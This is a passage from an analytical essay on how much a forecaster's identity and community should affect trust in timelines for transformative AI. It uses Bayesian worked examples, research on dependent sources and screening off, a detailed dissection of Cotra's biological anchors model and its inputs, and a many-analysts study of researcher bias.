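Suppose the same modeller forecasts "late" instead. The probability of that forecast is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16 if AI is coming soon, and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it isn't. The reader's 30% falls to 12%. If the reader trusted the modeller completely, it would fall to 10%, so the suspicion makes almost no difference here.

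This is because the forecast is also evidence of whether the modeller is reliable. Unreliable modellers nearly always say "soon", so a forecast of "soon" lowers the chance that this modeller is reliable from 60% to 39%, while a forecast of "late" raises it to 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to the critics. Suppose a sceptical economist is also 60% likely to be reliable, but forecasts "late" 90% of the time if unreliable. A reader who starts at 30% should then believe the following.

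| Who makes the forecast | After "soon" | After "late" |
|---|---|---|
| A surely reliable source | 63% | 10% |
| A partly reliable source that leans towards "soon" | 43% | 12% |
| A partly reliable source that leans towards "late" | 58% | 20% |

Anyone who discounts effective altruists when they forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon should also discount habitual sceptics when they forecast that it will take a long time. A forecast from either group deserves more weight when it goes against that group's usual view.

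American voters seem to treat newspapers this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used data on individuals' reading and voting intentions before the 2000 and 2004 elections. They found that a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate won votes, but that a left-leaning paper won fewer for a Democrat than a neutral or right-leaning paper did, and the reverse was true for Republicans. Brown University's announcement of the published paper (2011) gives estimates for 2000. The *New York Times*, which endorsed Al Gore, and the *Dallas Morning News*, which endorsed George W. Bush, each persuaded less than 1% of their readers to switch. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post*, whose endorsements were surprising, persuaded about 3%.

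The surprises were mild. Knight and Chiang estimated a 58% chance that the *Sun-Times* would endorse Gore, and it endorsed Bush. Their estimates also measure how readers reacted, not whether the surprising endorsements were wiser.

To apply this to a timeline model, a reader has to know which way its maker leaned. That is disputed for Cotra's model, since Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy favoured late dates rather than early ones.

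### Why two models from one community are not two confirmations

Suppose a second modeller, whom the reader trusts equally, also forecasts "soon". If the two modellers' reliability is independent, the reader can apply the ratio of 1.75 twice, which gives 57%.

But they may have learned from the same people and made the same assumptions, so that either both are reliable or neither is. The probability of two "soon" forecasts is then 0.8² × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.4 = 0.708 if AI is coming soon, and 0.2² × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.4 = 0.348 if it isn't. The ratio is about 2.03, so the reader reaches only 47%. The extra forecast adds 4 points to the original 43%, where an independent one would have added 14.

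The gap grows much wider with more forecasts. Ten "soon" forecasts from independent modellers would raise the reader's confidence from 30% to 99%. If the modellers share their reliability, ten would raise it only to 39%, which is lower than after one forecast. Reliable modellers make mistakes, so even if AI is coming soon, some of the ten should have said "late". When none of them do, a shared leaning becomes the better explanation. This drop depends on the invented numbers, in which unreliable modellers say "soon" more often (90%) than reliable ones do when AI is coming soon (80%). If the rate for unreliable modellers were below 80%, further agreement would keep raising the reader's confidence, though slowly.

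The effect also occurs outside forecasting. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse it in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They find that even a surprisingly low chance of a failure common to all the observations makes high confidence very hard to reach. In the cryptographic case, some analyses that ignored such failures had underestimated an error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

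In the extreme case, one person simply copies another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses it in a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. To see why, take the likelihood ratio for the guru's belief alone. Adding the follower's belief multiplies it by this fraction:

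P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and our confidence doesn't change. The fraction is also 1 for someone who goes along with the guru 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Another believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. That can happen because they reached the claim independently, or because they examined the guru's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

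In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The argument also does not apply when a follower chose a guru over several others because the guru seemed to know more. That choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if the follower does not discriminate between the guru's claims. People who defer to Cotra on timelines may have chosen her this way, in which case their deference is slight evidence that she is reliable.

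Most real communities fall between copying and independence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer with each other and sources that share a background. In their example, you think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow, and the available weather reports are right 80% of the time. Alex says there will be a storm, which raises your belief to 68%. Then Jessie says so too. If Alex and Jessie saw different reports, your belief should rise to 82%, but if they saw the same one, only to 76%.

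Cotra's and Davidson's models have all three kinds of connection, since Davidson built on Cotra's framework, received Cotra's feedback, and worked at the same foundation. So Davidson's date is closer to a revision of Cotra's than to a second opinion. The parts Davidson added, such as the economics of how AI speeds up AI research, could count as new evidence. Comments from outside reviewers like Korinek and Growiec could too, if those reviewers would have objected to a bad model, but we can't tell from an acknowledgement whether they agreed with the result.

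Dependence does not always make evidence worse. Pilditch and colleagues describe a measuring device that might be producing noise. If it gives the same reading twice, you have more reason to trust it, and that can be worth more than a reading from another device. Getting the same result twice from a timeline model is little help, since a spreadsheet with the same inputs returns the same answer whether or not its assumptions are sound.

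They also show that the calculation fails if you never meet Alex or Jessie and hear only from Danny, who has talked to both. How far you should trust Danny depends on how well Danny allowed for the overlap between them. You would have to put that level of trust into the calculation yourself, although it is what you wanted to find out. You have the same problem when you read a forecaster who has absorbed the opinions of a dozen colleagues. The 47% in the worked example is exact only because the example states exactly what the two modellers share.

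The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing!* (2024) that scientists must constantly rely on one another, and that the healthy amount of reliance differs from field to field. An outsider can't tell whether a group relies on itself too much without having much of the group's own expertise. People who reject climate science regularly dismiss its consensus as groupthink, and they could say "they all know each other" just as plausibly. A critic of timeline models therefore needs to identify what the models share. Readers can trace some of this in the published reports, such as a borrowed framework or a common input, but the influence of friendships is much harder to trace.

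### Goldman's cues for choosing between experts

The calculations above assumed a 60% chance of reliability. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but they may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some sign of who knows more. Levy replies that well-prepared debaters will seem more convincing than real experts who debate poorly, citing disputes over climate change. The dispute over biological anchors took place largely in long essays. Readers have more time to check a reply in an essay than in a live debate, but good writers still have an advantage.

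Agreement and appraisals may also not be independent evidence. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is not an established profession, and many of the people best placed to appraise Cotra's work belonged to the same small circle.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could be innocent, if companies mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked good. Even so, a reader who knows only who funded a study should give less weight to a favourable company-funded report and more weight to an unfavourable one.

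Goldman is more worried about a bias shared by a whole research group, because a layperson who consults other members will hear the same thing. He adds that researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders in order to protect their funding. Both worries are reasonable when one foundation pays for much of a field, though neither shows that bias changed the results.

Goldman thinks an expert's record may be the best cue. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. Forecasters of transformative AI can't yet be tested this way on their main prediction, though they have made shorter-range predictions that readers can check.

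Levy accepts that these cues are relevant and that people use them, but he objects that people can only use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A reader who trusts Open Philanthropy will look for endorsements there and find that Cotra does well, while a reader who trusts Gebru and Torres will ask different people and get a different answer. On Levy's view, the cues are least useful to someone who started out trusting the wrong people. Of the five cues, past record seems the least vulnerable to this objection, since people who trust different experts can still check whether a predicted eclipse happened.

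### Is the reliability figure just a guess?

Someone has to choose the 60%, and Bayes' rule provides no method for choosing it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this gap in the approach in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. A critic who dislikes a forecast could pick 20% out of prejudice and present the result as a calculation.

In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (2025), Scott Aikin, who studies argumentation, accepts that facts about a speaker can affect how much credit we give to a claim. These facts can matter even when the speaker has given an argument, if we depend on the speaker to tell us about all the relevant evidence. But he thinks that people find attacks on a speaker relevant when they hit opponents and irrelevant when they hit friends, much as sports fans see more fouls by the other team. He advises avoiding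 these arguments when other evidence is available.

Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how far attacks on a speaker's character changed people's beliefs, and concluded that people are extremely sensitive to whether the attack is relevant as evidence. This doesn't answer Aikin's worry, because people who judge relevance well in disputes where they have no side may still judge it badly when they have one.

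Refusing to choose a figure doesn't avoid the problem, though. A reader who takes the modeller's forecast at face value is in effect guessing that the chance of reliability is 100%, which is less plausible than most guesses.

A bad guess about a source's reliability also does limited damage. In the worked example, two readers start at 30%. After a "soon" forecast, the one who puts the chance of reliability at 20% moves to 33%, and the one who puts it at 90% moves to 56%. That is a wide range, but all of it is above 30%.

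A subtler misuse is to count the same suspicion twice. Collins and colleagues found that people rate a source as less reliable after hearing it say something unexpected, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the worked example, hearing "soon" lowered the chance that the modeller was reliable from 60% to 39%. But the formula's result of 43% already accounts for that drop. A reader who puts the 39% back into the formula for the same forecast gets 37%, which discounts the modeller twice for the same reason.

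Even without that error, people who start from different priors will come to trust the same source differently. Suppose one reader gave "soon" a 5% chance and another gave it 70%, and both thought the modeller 60% likely to be reliable. After one "soon" forecast, the sceptic thinks the modeller 28% likely to be reliable and the believer 51%. If the modeller then publishes something else, such as a forecast of how long takeoff will last, they will weigh it very differently, though neither has made a mistake. The danger grows when people treat the other side's claims as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues note that in computer simulations, groups who can do this typically polarise.

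Readers can partly guard against their own bias by deciding how much confidence to place in a source before looking at its forecast, or by asking whether they would have chosen the same figure if the forecast had been for a late date. Critics who place 30% confidence in an effective altruist's forecast and 90% in a sceptical economist's should be able to name a difference between the two people other than their conclusions. Experiments on researchers with strong prior views, and the forecasters' own track records, could replace some of the guesswork with evidence.

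## Does reading the whole model make its origin irrelevant?

Cotra published her timeline model in four long documents, along with code and spreadsheets, so a reader who doubts her judgement can try to work through the reasoning instead of relying on her. Whether that reader could still learn anything from facts about Cotra depends on how much of her reasoning she wrote down.

### How an argument screens off its author

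Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist called Barry and a fourteen-year-old delinquent called Charles. If each simply asserts something surprising about rocks, a listener should believe Barry far more readily. But if both then give equally good technical arguments in full, and the references check out, Barry has a minor advantage at best. Equal credentials don't make arguments matter less in the same way. If one speaker gives a good argument and the other a bad one, a listener should favour the good argument just as strongly after learning that the speakers have the same credentials.

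Yudkowsky explains this by the order of causes. When a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts come to believe it because they have seen that evidence. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists, and a listener who has the evidence no longer needs the sign. His example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. The chance of a slippery pavement is 9% if you know only that it is night, but 90% once you know the sprinkler is running, and also knowing that it is night doesn't change that.

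Probability theorists call this screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the definition from Reichenbach. A fact C screens off B as evidence for A when both of these hold:

P(A | B) > P(A)

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

Detectives look for fingerprints as evidence that a suspect was at the scene. Once they know the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. For a timeline model, A is a claim such as "transformative AI will arrive by 2052", B is a fact about who made the model, and C is the model itself. The same idea applies to facts that count against a claim, with the first inequality reversed.

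The second condition can fail. Facts about a modeller still matter after we've read the published argument if they are evidence about the date in some other way. Similarly, once we know a suspect was in the room, fingerprints in the room add nothing, but fingerprints on the knife still matter because they are evidence of guilt in another way.

Yudkowsky admits that who makes an argument always matters to some extent. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But he has a small correction to one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". All of this assumes the listener can follow the argument, which is otherwise just "impressive noises".

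A commenter under the essay objected that people rarely give their full case and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. The reply was that people still tend to trust authority too much when they could partly assess the argument. Seventeen years later, another commenter raised the opposite problem, that popular cranks do well because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details.

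The reader's own leanings matter too. Weatherson discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you solve a logic puzzle and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes most people worse at logic. Christensen thinks you should lose confidence in your answer, but Weatherson replies that your premises still entail it. That may be right about a proof, but someone who already expects AI soon and finds Cotra's biological comparisons persuasive doesn't have a proof.

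### From brains to a training bill

Cotra's framework in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. Cotra counts computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

The calculation begins with the human brain, which Cotra puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. That figure combines measurements of how many synapses there are and how often they fire with a judgement about how much arithmetic each firing is worth. Cotra then assumes that a transformative system would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than nature's. For the anchors based on neural networks, the cost of training is:

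training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the system uses per second of its own experience, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the system is better than another.

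Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶ and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. A worked example in the same document uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With these values, a one-second horizon gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP and a one-year horizon gives about 2 × 10³⁸. This roughly matches Cotra's reported range of 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

The worked example also contains an error that any reader with a calculator can find. It estimates the compute needed to train a system to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. The printed formula raises 10¹¹ to the power of 0.8, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the printed answer is 2 × 10²⁵. That answer is correct for the parameter count given just before, 3 × 10⁹, so the error is a typo that doesn't affect the result. Knowing who Cotra's employer or friends are wouldn't help anyone find this error or judge whether it matters.

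The horizon length, H, is much harder to check. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and finds anything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative system must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution produced this ability by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years. The argument for a short horizon is that much useful work, such as answering customers or writing code, comes in brief pieces, and that human feedback can replace results that take a long time to arrive. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing a year instead of a second changes the answer by a factor of 30 million.

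The other anchors are simpler. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raises this about a thousandfold, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The evolution anchor assumes 10²¹ creatures alive at any one time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a tiny worm's, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor replaces the parameter count with the 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes in human DNA.

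Cotra also reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built the system if so little were enough. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and made no correction above 10²⁷ FLOP. These were the resulting estimates and the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | Typical FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
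|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The weights depend, in Cotra's words, on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She put an 80% chance on the long-horizon estimate, or less compute, being enough, but could see how somebody might say 33%. That person would have two-thirds of their probability on the evolution anchor or something requiring even more compute, and their median date would probably fall near the end of the century or after it. A reader can follow the whole argument for 80% and still not know whether to choose 80% or 33%.

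### From a training bill to a date

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out Cotra's projections for prices, spending and algorithms, and quotes her reasons.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She extrapolated this from a trend, with some allowance for new kinds of chip, and considered the forecast the part of her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken". The semiconductor industry publishes detailed forecasts of its own costs, but Cotra had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert.

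She guessed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a single run might cost $100 billion by 2040. She reasoned from the $50–100 billion in cash that the relevant companies held and what they could borrow. Spending would eventually reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year.

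In published measurements, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed task every 13 to 16 months. Cotra used a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark that they can aim at directly. She also assumed that algorithms could improve by at most a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

These projections show how much a disputed input matters. Suppose the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two years. Affordable effective computation then doubles 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 times a year. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 2.6 years. If training needs ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the projected date moves about 2.6 years later.

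Growth slows later. A tenfold increase takes about 3.5 years once spending reaches its ceiling, and about 7.5 years once algorithms can't improve any further. The same error therefore shifts a distant date by more years than a near one.

If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, F and P both rise tenfold and the requirement rises by a factor of about 60, which delays the date by nearly five years at the fastest rate. Changing the horizon from a second to a year delays it by at least 19 years, and possibly by more than 50. Readers who find it absurd to compare computers with brains are objecting to a less important assumption than the horizon length, which is easy to overlook.

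| Input | Cotra's figure | How she got it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Measured |
| Information in the genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes | Measured |
| Past algorithmic progress on fixed tasks | Requirement halves every 13–16 months | Measured |
| Parameters in a transformative system | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Extrapolated from existing networks |
| Growth of training data with network size | Exponent of 0.8 | Extrapolated from existing networks |
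| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Extrapolated, then adjusted |
| System's computation compared with a brain's | Ten times as much | Judged |
| Horizon length | One second to several years | Judged |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| Future algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2–3.5 years | Judged, starting from measurements |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, rising to 1% of output | Judged |

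For the measured inputs, a reader can trust a biologist or a benchmark instead of Cotra. For the extrapolated inputs, the reader can look at the trend but has to decide whether it will last. Cotra's stated reasons for the judged inputs are only part of what persuaded her. For example, she supports the 20% weight on the short-horizon anchor partly by saying that several researchers she spoke to found it plausible. Nobody else can question those researchers or find out how she chose them.

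Even sympathetic experts rely on the people behind the model. Cotra's adjustments for the inefficiency of human engineering draw on a short investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human inventions took roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who defends biological anchors says that he couldn't repeat the comparison as intended, and that he is "deferring to the authors" on which quantities to compare. Although he has read the argument, his confidence in this step still depends on his opinion of the people who made it. He also wonders why the size of a brain should correspond to the size of a network, when one could compare the computation used to train each.

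### Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's

Davidson's model takes its training requirement from biological anchors, so it inherits the horizon length and the weights. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model then divides AI research into many tasks, and that the speed of research depends partly on the share of tasks AI has automated.

At 2.6 years for each factor of ten, crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation would take about ten years. Davidson's median simulated takeoff lasts about three years, so most of the difference has to come from faster growth in spending and from AI systems that help with AI research. When Davidson published the model in early 2023, no laboratory had handed over much of its research to AI, so there was little of this help to measure. A reader can check that the equations give three years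 under these assumptions, but accepting that estimate also requires accepting the assumptions, many of which rest mainly on the judgement of Davidson and the reviewers.

In the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project instead extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of the projection, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before.

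Under this assumption, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes d months, all the doublings together take d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = 10d months. With a first doubling of six months, AI can handle tasks of any length within five years, whether it starts from tasks that take a minute or a day. If each doubling took 5% less time instead, the limit would be ten years.

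In 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal criticised these growth assumptions at length, arguing that they largely determined the forecast but had little support in theory or data. The model's authors replied that forecasters with reasons to expect faster growth should use their judgement to adjust for it, even if they have no data on how much faster it will be.

The authors are right that steady exponential growth would also have been a choice, and possibly a worse one. But if they defend the 10% as their expert judgement, they can't also say that facts about them are irrelevant, because how good their judgement is, and which way it leans, is evidence about the date.

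Alexander made a similar observation about the debate over Cotra's report, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*. He wrote that the model is explicit, but that people rely on intuition to make and dispute every decision about how to build or use it.

### What publication leaves hidden

Even perfect documentation covers only the version of a model that its maker chose to publish. Suppose there are several reasonable ways to build a timeline model, and each has a 60% chance of giving the answer "soon" if AI is coming soon and a 30% chance if it isn't (these numbers are invented). One modeller builds a single version and publishes it whatever the result. Another, who expects AI soon, builds up to three versions and publishes the first that gives the answer "soon".

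Both modellers might publish the same spreadsheet with the answer "soon". The first modeller is twice as likely to get that answer if AI is coming soon as if it isn't (0.6 / 0.3), so a reader who starts at 30% should move to 46%. The second modeller's chance of getting at least one "soon" to publish is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 if AI is coming soon and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 if it isn't. That ratio is only 1.42, so the reader should move to 38%. The maker still matters here even after the reader has seen the whole spreadsheet, because the maker's hopes affected which spreadsheet the reader saw.

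Suppose the second modeller had published all three versions, two of which gave the answer "late". The reader would multiply the ratios for the three answers, and their estimate would drop to 22%. The modeller's hopes would then be irrelevant, because the reader would have every result, not just the one the modeller wanted. The example assumes that the versions' errors are independent. Variants of one spreadsheet usually share most of their inputs, so in practice choosing among them would have a smaller effect.

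At least one earlier version of Cotra's model differed from the published one. In a presentation some months before the report came out, the lifetime anchor assumed about as much computation as one human lifetime, without the thousandfold increase used in the report. The resulting distribution had two separate humps. This became public only because someone who had seen the presentation asked about it under the report's announcement. The change raised that anchor's computation requirement, which would tend to make the forecast later, so it is poor evidence that Cotra was steering towards an early date. But someone who read only the finished documents would not have known to ask about it.

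Cotra is unusually open about some of her choices. She saw good reasons to lower the evolution anchor, because engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests than nature did. She left it unchanged, partly to keep the report simple and partly because she might have missed factors that would raise it, and she called this "an easy fudge". She also noticed that lowering it would have put it below the long-horizon estimate, which seemed strange. So she chose this input partly by looking at the result it would give. That may be sensible, and it isn't dishonest, but most such decisions probably go unrecorded because modellers hardly notice making them.

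Considerations the modeller never thought of are even harder to find. Cotra's model has no input for AI systems that speed up AI research before transformative AI arrives. The researcher who defends her method in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post thinks this omission is the main reason her dates were too late. Checking the existing inputs would not have revealed it. Readers had to think of it themselves or learn of it from Davidson's later model.

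A modeller's background can suggest where to look for gaps like this one. People who have spent years discussing how AI might surprise the world may be more practised at thinking of reasons for speed than of obstacles, such as slow adoption by businesses. But this omission made the forecast later, the opposite of what a critic of that community would have guessed.

### Can critics simply change the inputs?

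Defenders of these models can reply that anyone can replace the authors' judgements with their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. About thirty of them answered questions close to three of Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar and the institute put their median answers into her spreadsheet.

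| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The median was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive answers and after 2100 with their most conservative ones. Their forecast of slower growth in spending made the biggest difference. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this had a limited effect because Cotra's model caps that progress. At their rate, algorithms improve a thousandfold in about 16 years, which is at or near the cap for most of the anchors.

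Outsiders with no stake in Cotra's conclusion moved her date by four decades using only her spreadsheet. This is good evidence that she didn't rig the model to produce one answer, and also that the answer depends heavily on whose judgement goes into it.

However, the tournament had no questions about the horizon length, the anchor weights or anything else that determines the training requirement, so those inputs remained Cotra's. As Hadshar points out, the outputs are very sensitive to them. The tournament's questions also didn't exactly match the inputs they were used for. The question on algorithms covered image classification up to 2030, whereas Cotra needed progress towards transformative AI up to 2100. To make the two comparable, Hadshar needed to know how much Cotra had slowed down the published rates. Cotra's report doesn't explain the method, so Hadshar had to guess a factor of 1.7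 from the figures at either end. The guess barely affected the results, but even careful readers with every document couldn't reconstruct one of the main adjustments.

The superforecasters also didn't believe the result. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They gave 13% for artificial general intelligence by the same date, under a definition that didn't require such growth. Even so, most of them seem to have doubted something they couldn't change in the spreadsheet. For example, a critic who thinks computation isn't the main bottleneck can't express this by adjusting the price of computation.

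Changing the inputs can also just replace one person's judgement with another's. In *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a reader goes through the same disagreements one at a time. On spending, the reader ignores the superforecasters, because their figures for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong, and extends Cotra's doubling time slightly to three years. That is sensible, but anyone relying on the new date has to ask about this reader's leanings as well.

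Research can improve some inputs. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed the existing criticisms of the evolution anchor and worked out an alternative estimate from thermodynamics. Such scrutiny makes a model author's identity matter less, but the two of them spent about ten hours a week for two months on this one anchor, which has a 10% weight.

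### Where the maker still matters

Once a reader, or someone the reader trusts, has checked the arithmetic, the measurements and the logic that connects the inputs to the date, the reader learns nothing more about them from knowing who built the model. Most people who cite Cotra's date of 2052 have checked none of these. They are taking the whole model on trust, so her reliability matters to all of it.

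Even for someone who has read the whole model, knowing who built it helps in assessing the inputs set by judgment, the choice of what to model, and the decision to stop revising. These also affect the forecast date most. The horizon length alone can move it by decades, and the rate at which doublings speed up can move the AI Futures Project's projection five years in either direction.

The judgement calls Cotra describes mostly made her date later, so they give a reader little reason to move it later still to correct for enthusiasm. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than the published measurements showed. She left the evolution anchor high although she saw reasons to lower it. She also assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century, and called that assumption "somewhat conservative". If effective altruists' hopes or fears biased the model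 towards early dates, the bias isn't visible in these choices.

On the other hand, authors who want to convince sceptics have more reason to point out their cautious choices than their less cautious ones. A list of conservative assumptions is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it seems. It would be more useful to know what date Cotra expected before building the model, what dates the early versions produced, and which reviewers' objections she rejected. These are also facts about the model's origin, and they reveal more about its hidden choices than her membership of a particular movement does. A modeller could supply most of them by keeping a dated log of every version and its result.

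## Do researchers' prior views shape their results?

Without a log of discarded versions, nobody can tell from a single timeline model how much its maker's views influenced the result. Social scientists study the same problem in their own work by running many-analysts studies, in which the organisers give many researchers the same data and the same question. Anyone can then check whether researchers with different views reach different answers. The study most directly relevant to bias is about immigration, and researchers have spent much of 2026 arguing over what it shows.

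### Seventy-one teams with the same data

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams used data from a long-running international survey that asks people whether the government should provide things like health care, housing and jobs. Before any analysis, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Each team then reproduced a 2014 study that had found no effect in 17 European countries, and extended it in whatever way it thought best. Everyone who finished became a co-author, so no team needed a striking result to get published.

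The teams sent back 1,253 estimates. The organisers converted them to a common measure, the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates clustered around zero, but at the 10th percentile support fell by about 7 percentage points, and at the 90th it rose by about 5. Breznau and colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain this spread.

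Some of the spread can be explained without bias. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams tested different hypotheses, since they could choose among six areas of social policy and at least two measures of immigration. Immigration might well affect support for pensions and for housing differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the usual situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some suitable data and must decide the rest.

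Analysts also differ on questions that have little to do with politics. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way. A wide spread of answers is therefore evidence of bias only if the answers correlate with the researchers' views.

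### An effect that appears after adjustment

George Borjas, a Harvard economist, examined the public data from the immigration study and thought that the researchers' prior views did correlate with their results. *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Breznau suspected a fluke that would disappear under other statistical models. Borjas and Breznau tested this together and published their reanalysis, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, in January 2026.

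A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured looser laws. Any other team counted as anti-immigration if at least one member strongly favoured tougher laws.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates in the lowest tenth and statistically significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
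| Estimates in the highest tenth and statistically significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average score from blind reviewers (in standard deviations) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages of the two opposed groups differ by only 0.033. The groups differ more in their extreme estimates. City Journal's account of the study, written in the study authors' voice, also calls the average skew small and emphasizes the extremes.

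Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for the teams' size, academic disciplines, statistical skills and experience with the topic. The gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. If the gap is real, it is large, at about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

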